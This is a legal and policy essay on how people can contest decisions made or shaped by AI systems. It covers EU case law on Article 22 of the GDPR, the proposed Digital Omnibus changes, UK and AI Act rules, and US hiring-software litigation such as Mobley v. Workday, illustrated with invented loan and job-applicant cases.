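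In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" and held that nobody has to invoke it individually for a breach to occur. A regulator can therefore act against a company even if the people affected never objected or never found out.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA estimates the probability that a person will pay their debts and sells the score to banks and other companies. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the ruling, after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued it. The administrative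 court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself a decision.

SCHUFA argued that it only prepares decisions and that the banks make them. If the Court had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but claimed to have decided nothing, while the bank, which had made the decision, could not explain the score and could always point to an employee who had dealt with the application.

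The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

In another invented case, Marta asks her city's credit fund for €5,000 to repair her van. A language model reads her 40-page file and returns the word "refuse", a short summary and a rationale. An official called Weber signs the letter. If Weber follows the model's recommendation in nearly every case, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the recommendation counts as the decision and that his signature does not exempt it from Article 22. Justin Fox's use of ChatGPT on the humanities grants would probably have met this test easily.

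But how often Weber agrees with the model is weak evidence by itself. Suppose he signs 400 recommendations in a month and departs from 4. His record would look the same whether he corrected the model's only 4 mistakes or changed 4 at random without reading anything. To tell the two apart, the city could have Weber decide a sample of files before he sees the recommendation, or add files with a known mistake and count how many he catches. Marta can do neither, and she normally won't even have the figure of 4 in 400.

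An Austrian case is closer to Weber's position than a bank loan is. The country's public employment service had developed software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. A lower court had held that Article 22 did not apply because the counsellors made the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's supreme administrative court set that judgment aside and required the lower court to examine how far the estimates determined the counsellors' decisions in practice. An official's formal power to decide otherwise is therefore not enough to keep a system outside Article 22.

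The ruling is harder to apply to a model that only summarises. Suppose the fund's model makes no recommendation and reduces Marta's file to ten lines, leaving out a letter from her bank confirming that she has repaid an old debt. Weber reads the ten lines and refuses the loan. The selection of facts has effectively decided the case, though the model produced no score that leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court's reasoning about gaps in protection supports Marta, but it ruled on narrower facts. Her best argument would be that Weber never opened the file and so could not correct the omission.

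The ruling also affects companies that sell such tools. One that screens applicants itself and sends its customers a recommendation is in much the same position as SCHUFA, and may have to answer Marta's questions directly. If the city writes the prompt and only rents the model, the city is more likely to have to answer her, although it may know little about how the model works.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

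A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the ruling. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the agency refused, citing trade secrets. A federal court decided in CK's favour in 2019. When she tried to have that judgment enforced, Vienna's city authorities concluded that the agency had already done enough, although it had given her nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

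Scholars had disagreed for years about whether people could demand an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that they could not, because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in a recital and Article 15 requires no more than general information about how a system works. On 27 February 2025 the Court rejected this reading and held that the person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation "actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result. The Court reasoned that without this she could not effectively express her point of view or contest the decision.

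The Court also said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how. The Court suggested that the organisation could do this by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

For Marta, the words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling. The fund could send her the model's rationale, which is short and easy to read, but it may describe a procedure that the model did not follow. A better answer would include the rules in the prompt, the documents that the model received, its full output, and an account of what Weber did with it. This record would still not describe the model's internal calculation, and an operator of a large language model has no simple formula to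 give her. It is an open question whether a court would accept the record of inputs and outputs as the "procedure and principles".

The fund could, however, make the comparison that the Court suggested. It would change one fact in Marta's file and run the file through the model many times, because the output can vary. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 94 of 100 runs on the original file and in 12 of 100 runs with the letter about the repaid debt added. Marta would then know that she was probably refused because the letter was missing, and she could contest the refusal on that ground. The test explains only the model's recommendation. If Weber had his own reasons for refusing, the fund would have to explain those separately.

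Huang and Grote's objection to such explanations applies here. If the fund tests only the effect of a higher income, Marta learns how to get the next loan but not whether this refusal was wrong. The Court did not require organisations to test the changes that would help a person challenge a decision, such as a different surname or nationality. Marta can ask for these tests, and the ruling gives her a reasonable argument for them, because a fact that changes the outcome is part of how the fund used her data.

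Austrian law generally excluded access when disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that national law may not fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach to X's notes on Mekić in 2026. A software company that regards its prompt as a secret can therefore no longer refuse access just by claiming secrecy. But Marta would have to file a complaint or a lawsuit over a €5,000 loan before anyone independent read the prompt, and CK spent more than five years in litigation over a phone contract.

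### Uber drivers before the Amsterdam courts

Unlike SCHUFA, which sent its scores to other companies, Uber used its software on its own drivers, and it said that its employees had checked the results. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, with the support of Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber there because its European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

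In one of the cases, Uber had closed drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that members of a specialist team investigated each case and had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken with the drivers before dismissing them. The Court of Appeal concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and Uber had to explain the decisions.

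The other two cases were about access to information. The court ordered the companies to disclose more about how their software allocated rides, set fares and rated drivers, and it found that secrecy could not justify leaving the drivers without an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order in the dismissal case and owed €584,000 in penalties.

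The court's approach matches the 2018 guidelines of the data protection authorities, which require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it does not count. The Amsterdam ruling adds that a company relying on human involvement has to show what its employees did. A general description of the procedure will not persuade a court that looks closely.

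If Marta sued, the city would therefore have to show more than Weber's signature: that he had the whole file and enough time to read it, that he understood lending and the model's typical mistakes, and that his superiors let him depart from its recommendation. A note in his own words about the bank's letter would be good evidence, but a paragraph copied from the model's rationale would be evidence against him. Experiments on reviewers can test whether people in his position notice a model's mistakes even under good conditions.

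### The fine of €824,990,000

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case began with complaints from 171 Uber drivers in France, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published on 8 October 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, collected the complaints and submitted them to the French authority, which passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

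Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, but that it had since stopped both violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

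The part about temporary deactivation could apply to many other systems. Organisations often let software stop something at once and have a person review it later, calling the first step a precaution. The Dutch authority treated an automatic suspension as a decision in its own right, since the driver loses income from the first day. If the courts agree, a fund that lets a language model freeze the next instalment of Marta's loan because her documents look suspicious would be making a solely automated decision, even if Weber reviews it a week later. The fund would need one of the three exceptions for the freeze itself.

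The case also shows that the ban covers simple software. Anyone can understand a rule that closes an account when the average rating drops below a fixed number, but a driver who knew about it would still need a way to argue that the bad ratings came from passengers who disliked his accent.

The drivers who complained will not receive any of the fine. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage from a breach, but each driver has to claim it. A final finding against Uber would make those claims easier. The authority's decision came eight years after the drivers lost their accounts in 2018. It may mainly affect other companies, because Article 22 had seen little enforcement on this scale and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching it.

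### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's new version of Article 22 and early amendments to it. The text comes from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. One member state holds the Council's presidency for six months and drafts the compromises. Under the Commission's version, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that the article already lists.

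Forbidding something except in three situations is logically the same as allowing it only in those three. The new wording could still have consequences, because the first paragraph no longer refers to a person's right. People can go to court over breaches of their rights under the GDPR, and a company might argue that the new paragraph only regulates its conduct rather than giving people a right.

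The larger change concerns the contract exception. The Commission wanted a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present an organisation has to explain why it needs software to make the decision, and the 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly. Their example is a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job, which may have no practical way of sorting them by hand. Marta's fund, with 400 files a month and an official to read them, would struggle to show the same. Under the Commission's version it would no longer have to show that Weber couldn't make the decisions.

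According to the proposed recital 38, the purpose was legal certainty. This argument has some merit. A person could in principle take almost any decision that software takes, so under a very strict reading the contract exception would almost never apply, and companies cannot tell in advance how strict a regulator will be. Under the recital, an organisation that can choose between equally effective automated solutions should also use the less intrusive one, but this rule compares software only with other software, not with a human decision-maker. The safeguards would have stayed, so Marta could still have demanded human intervention and contested the refusal, but only after the fact and only if she knew she could.

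Digital rights groups opposed the change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a European network of such groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and says the proposal would weaken it. The governments were also sceptical. The first compromise draft, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the new version of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and the removal of several other proposed changes to the GDPR.

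In April the presidency circulated a second compromise that restored part of the proposal. The accompanying note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the text keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the article's character as a right. Under the note, recital 38 will clarify the contract exception, so that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without software.

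A draft of 21 May by the Council of the European Union (2026) restores a person's "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision, followed by the three exceptions, and keeps the safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and contestation. Recital 38 confirms that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could also make it. The governments thus returned to the form of Article 22 but accepted much of what the Commission had wanted on contracts. The recital could matter more to Marta than the restored wording, because it weakens her argument that the fund had no need to automate.

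Supporters of the Commission's plan were disappointed with the drafts as a whole. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council is trimming the law, lengthening the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. It is criticising the GDPR changes in general, but the description fits the treatment of the contract exception quite well. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, likewise calls the Council's approach a step in entirely the wrong direction.

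On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on their negotiating position, Council document ST 14756/2026. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an assessment of the consequences first. Rudl's article and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focus on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookie banners. Neither mentions Article 22, so the spring drafts are the best guide to the governments' view of automated decisions, although the wording may have changed between May and October.

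The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report, which largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that, and the current Article 22, as the Court interpreted it, applies until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

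The Omnibus's proposed change to the right of access could affect challenges as much as the dispute over Article 22. CK, Mekić and the Uber drivers all used this right to get evidence. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting her data. This might cover someone who asks for her file to contest a refused loan. The existing case law is more generous. In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a copy of his records to prepare a claim against his dentist, without giving a reason.

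The Council's May draft narrows the Commission's idea by requiring the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. But one example in recital 35 of that draft is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An honest request for evidence should not fall under this example, since finding the facts helps a court. A company in a lawsuit may disagree, and even a refusal that is later overturned would delay the person who needs the evidence.

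### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 more radically than the European Commission proposed to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026.

Under the new rules, an organisation generally no longer needs a contract, a law or consent as a special justification for taking significant decisions solely by automated means. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, which Article 22B allows only under narrow conditions. For all other decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

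Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Amsterdam judges applied a similar test without such a definition. Article 22D lets the government decide by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. The government could use this power to protect people against token review, or to declare a quick glance sufficient. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

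In Britain, Marta's fund could let the model refuse her loan without involving Weber, as long as it told her and gave her a real chance to respond. If her file contained a medical report and the model relied on it, the fund would need to meet the stricter conditions. One objection is that this shifts the burden to her. Nobody has to justify the automation, and a wrong decision stands if the person is too busy or discouraged to complain.

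There is also a case for the British approach. In the EU an organisation gains from disguising automation, because an employee's signature may free it from Article 22 and from the duty to explain. A British organisation has less reason to do this, though one with a nominal reviewer can still claim that it owes no safeguards. Marta may be better off if software openly refuses her and she has a good appeal than if Weber signs the refusal without a real review and she has no appeal. That depends on whether organisations staff the appeals properly, and the rules have applied for less than a year.

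### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives people a right to an explanation even when an official has really examined their case. Article 86 applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

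Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely". If Weber studied Marta's file carefully, disagreed with half of the model's summary and still refused the loan, Article 22 would not help her, but Article 86 could. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These include credit scoring, recruitment, and access to education and public benefits. Content moderation is not on the list, so Leyla would have to rely on the DSA.

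The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | No ban, but a right to an explanation |
| Effect of real human involvement | Article no longer applies | Safeguards no longer apply | None |
| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a hearing and contestation, plus an explanation under Article 15 | Information, a chance to reply, human intervention and contestation | Explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
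| Who must answer | Whoever takes the decision, which can be a scoring agency | Whoever takes the decision or has it taken | The organisation that uses the system |

Article 86 does not give people a right to a new decision. Marta could learn that the model's summary had omitted the letter from her bank, but she would need another route, such as the fund's complaints procedure or a court, to get the refusal changed. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for solely automated decisions the right to an explanation will normally come from the GDPR.

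The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86 and for most duties concerning the high-risk systems in Annex III. On 29 June 2026 the Council adopted a law amending the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. This law postpones the chapter with the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so a company can argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. A person who asks for an explanation before then may have to litigate that point first, and would do better to base her request on Article 15 of the GDPR if she can show that nobody really reviewed her case.

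## Job applicants rejected by software

Article 22 covers online recruitment without human intervention, but applicants can rarely tell whether software rejected them. In an invented example, Nora, a 52-year-old payroll clerk, is one of 300 applicants for a job at a chain of garden centres. A language model compares every CV with the advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The recruiter sees only the 25 applicants rated strong or good and interviews six of them. The model rates Nora "fair" and writes "no experience with the required payroll program", because her CV lists the program under its former name. At one in the morning, the company sends her a rejection email that only thanks her and wishes her luck.

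The company gives no reason and does not mention the software. Surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). There have been few lawsuits, and experts say this is partly because applicants do not know that an employer used such a tool.

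Leyla could point to the platform's own rule, but Nora may have no rule to point to, because a private employer can generally reject a good candidate by mistake without breaking any law. She would have a legal claim mainly if the employer discriminated, for instance because of her age. Nora may have two complaints, that the model misread her CV and that it marks down older applicants. Her options for each depend on where the job is.

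### Germany

If the job is in Leipzig, Nora's best first step is to request access to her data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company normally has a month to answer and should include the rating and the rationale. It might also say that the recruiter chose the six interviewees and the software only sorted the applications. This defence is weak after the SCHUFA ruling, because the recruiter never saw Nora's CV. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* warns employers that a tool can determine the outcome just by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

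If Article 22 applies, the company must normally let Nora have a person reconsider her application. The rationale is useful because it contains a single factual claim, which Nora can disprove with a page from the software maker's website. The recruiter can check that page in a minute. But the company doesn't have to keep the job open while she waits for an answer.

The rationale would be much less useful for showing age discrimination, since a model that marks down older applicants can still write a rationale about payroll software. She would also have to act quickly, because Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has long given applicants only two months from the rejection to claim compensation. An employer's silence can count in her favour, though. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), a software engineer sued a German company that had turned her down twice without an interview. The EU Court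 of Justice held that the engineer had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court may treat a refusal to give any information as one sign of discrimination.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027, with a focus on Article 22 and the right of access. National authorities take part voluntarily, and each can send out questionnaires, open new investigations or follow up old ones. As of 3 December 2026 they had not settled on a common method, according to Privacy Track. An authority could ask for figures that Nora can't get, such as how often recruiters open the CV of someone rated "fair". The Dutch fine against Uber gives employers reason to take such questions seriously.

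### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. The AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" amounted to compelled speech. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal judge suspended enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on what employers and others must tell people and allow them to do.

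If Nora applies in Denver after that date, the employer must tell her that it uses automated decision-making technology. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the technology played. She can then ask what kinds of personal data it used, correct any wrong data, and request human review. The law applies whenever the software's output materially influences a decision, so the employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter pick from the top 25. In this respect the law is broader than Article 22.

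The weak points of Colorado's law are the quality of the reasons and the strength of the review. Employers owe a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and an employer with 294 rejected applicants may argue that it isn't. The Colorado Department of Law published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill's comment on the draft for Contestability, argues that an applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. Thornhill asks for reasons specific to the decision, and for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered.

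The comment also distinguishes wrong data from wrong inferences, which matters for Nora. Every entry on her CV is true, so she has nothing to correct. The mistake is in what the model inferred from the program's old name. She needs the review, and she needs to know what the model inferred before she can sensibly ask for one.

### California

California has two relevant sets of rules. The first is the state privacy agency's regulations, which businesses using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover larger businesses, such as those with yearly revenue above roughly $27 million, and technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the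 authority to change the decision. The garden centre's recruiter met none of these conditions in Nora's case.

The company must notify Nora before it uses the technology. She can then ask what the system's logic is, what it output about her, and how the company used that output. This should reveal the rationale. The regulations also let people opt out of automated decisions, with an exception for hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception doesn't have to offer an appeal to a person. In Sacramento, Nora could probably discover the mistake about the payroll program but could not make anyone reconsider the decision. In Denver, she could ask for a review but might not learn what to complain about.

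The second set is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal, so it does not protect rejected applicants. If Nora had been hired and software had later recommended firing her, the employer could not have relied on the software alone. If it had relied primarily on the software, a reviewer would have had to corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews, and the employer would have had to notify her afterwards. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500 per violation, which only public authorities can enforce. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required advance notice.

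A duty to corroborate would suit hiring well. A recruiter who had to find support for "no experience with the required payroll program" would have to open the CV, and might notice that it lists the program under its old name.

| Rules | In force | Cover a rejected applicant? | What Nora could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Since 2018 | Yes | Her data, and a human review if nobody really examined her application |
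| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Notice, a description of the software's role, correction, and review where commercially reasonable |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if software replaced the recruiter's judgement | Notice, the logic and the output, but often no appeal |
| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | No | Nothing |

### Mobley v. Workday

Nora cannot sue under Colorado's law or California's privacy regulations, because only public authorities enforce them, but she can sue for discrimination. The leading American case is against a company that supplies hiring software. In its orders, the court describes the company's tools as artificial intelligence and machine learning, which may or may not include language models.

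Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a maker of personnel software, and that every employer rejected him. He could show the court the times of the rejection emails, but no score or rationale. For one job, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that such emails made it plausible that software had made the decision.

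Workday argued that it only sells software and that the laws against discrimination bind employers. Lin rejected this because those laws also cover an employer's agents, and a company becomes an agent when employers delegate to it a traditional employer function, such as rejecting candidates. She gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling its customers. If vendors could not be liable, nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, because the employers didn't know about it. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Lin explains that a spreadsheet maker is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin's reasoning resembles the SCHUFA ruling in closing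 a gap in responsibility between the company that assesses people and the one that issues the decision.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The main remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. They don't have to show that the software was wrong about any one CV. Workday argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring such a claim, and could cite two federal appeals courts in support, as HR Dive reported. Lin disagreed in March 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had backed Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using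 disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, so private lawsuits now matter more.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people have to join individually. It is open to applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday speculated that this could mean "hundreds of millions" of people, and Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave the victims uninformed. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) also describes a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending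 or impossible to score. Workday denied that this amounts to recommending anyone.

More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit against Workday. In June 2026 Judge Lin also ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. But a CV with a graduation date of 1995, like Mobley's, reveals roughly how old someone is, so software without a field for age could still discriminate by age.

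On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people at all.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and each employer chooses which features to switch on, so the court would have to examine the question job by job.
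- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.
- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because if 300 people apply for one job, 299 will be rejected or hear nothing with or without software. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants reach an interview at the two groups of employers. The argument about missing evidence is stronger legally, but the vendor making it benefits from the fact that employers did not tell these applicants whether software had scored them. Notices like those Colorado will require would give future plaintiffs part of that evidence.

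The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the remaining plaintiffs would have to sue one by one, which few people would do over a job they didn't get. The judge has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, did receive reasons. She says some employers told her she lacked a minimum requirement that she met, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Nora needs a reason like this, which an applicant can check against their own CV. It points to a mistake, but Hughes would still need figures about other applicants to show that the mistake had to do with age.

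### Could credit-reporting law open the file?

Since 1970 the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has let people see and dispute what reporting agencies tell lenders and employers about them. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy and a description of her rights, then send another notice after the rejection. If she disputes an entry, the agency has to investigate it, normally within 30 days. This procedure would be better for Nora than any of the new state rules, because she needs to learn of a mistake before the job is gone.

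Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in January 2026 to bring its scores under this law. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold secretly collects often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. Eightfold uses its own large language model for the scoring, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), so the case concerns the kind of system that rejected Nora. The plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the model is biased. The law provides $100 to $1,000 in damages for each wilful violation, as Jones Walker notes.

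The case against Eightfold depends on whether a match score is a consumer report. The law covers companies that assemble information about people for others, and the plaintiffs say that Eightfold does this with data from social media and other online sources. Eightfold answers that it uses data that candidates shared or its customers supplied. When it asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, it described itself as a maker of software that employers use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument is reasonable, since an employer that reads CVs with its own tools is clearly not a reporting agency. Federal guidance from 2024 treated some hiring scores as consumer reports, but the government has since withdrawn it.

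Even if applicants win, they might get their data from Eightfold but have to rely on the employer's copy of the report for their score, because the law lets people see their file at the agency but exempts "risk scores or predictors". The credit-reporting theory is weakest when the employer's tool uses only the CV the applicant sent, as in Nora's case.

### How stable are a model's rankings and reasons?

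If Nora does get the rating and the rationale, their value depends partly on whether the model would produce them again. In a ranking, small variations matter most near the cut-off. Suppose a model scores CVs from 0 to 100, and the same CV's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one applicant's average score is 1 point higher than another's, and the variations are independent and normally distributed, the applicant with the lower average will score higher in about 36% of runs. An employer that runs the model once and interviews the top 25 would not see this variation.

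Details unrelated to the job, such as an applicant's name, can also change results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar a CV and a job description are. They combined more than 500 CVs with some 500 job descriptions and changed only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates, which would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

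The two results partly conflict on gender, so an applicant cannot assume that a tool is biased in a particular direction without testing it. The models in both experiments are old. The effect in the second experiment is too small for individual applicants to detect from their own applications, which explains why they can do so little. To detect a fall in the interview rate from 12% to 10% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need roughly 3,900 applications from each group, and Mobley has a little over 100. Someone with access to the model could find the effect much faster by submitting the same CV many times under different names, but Nora cannot do this.

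The model's rationale wouldn't reliably show why it rated Nora "fair", since Roy and colleagues found that models' justifications often don't match their decisions. The rationale is most useful to Nora when it contains a factual claim about her CV, because she can ask for a review if the claim is false, whether or not it caused the rating. If she corrects the mistake and the model still rates her "fair", the company should run the model repeatedly with and without the mistake before concluding that it made no difference.

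### Employers' objections

Employers say they use software because they receive too many applications to read, and applicants now add to the volume by using AI to apply automatically. A right to human review could bring back the work that the software was meant to save. If the 294 people the garden centre did not interview complained as often as users of TikTok (6 per 100 decisions) or YouTube (23), they would send between 18 and 69 requests. At ten minutes each, that is 3 to 11.5 hours for one vacancy. A company with 200 vacancies a year would need between a third of a full-time employee and rather more than one. Small employers would find this hard, and the number of requests could rise sharply if applicants let AI agents dispute every rejection. Employers could limit the burden by asking applicants for a specific objection, but only if they have given a specific reason for the rejection.

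Employers also object to the number of duties. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, told the Guardian that California's new workplace laws set up "10 hoops" for every tool, which she considers unrealistic. The objection has some force against long notices about every minor tool, but less against passing on a one-sentence reason that the model has already written. An employer would need to check that reason first, and may fear that applicants will use it as evidence, but applicants should be able to do so if the reason is false or discriminatory.

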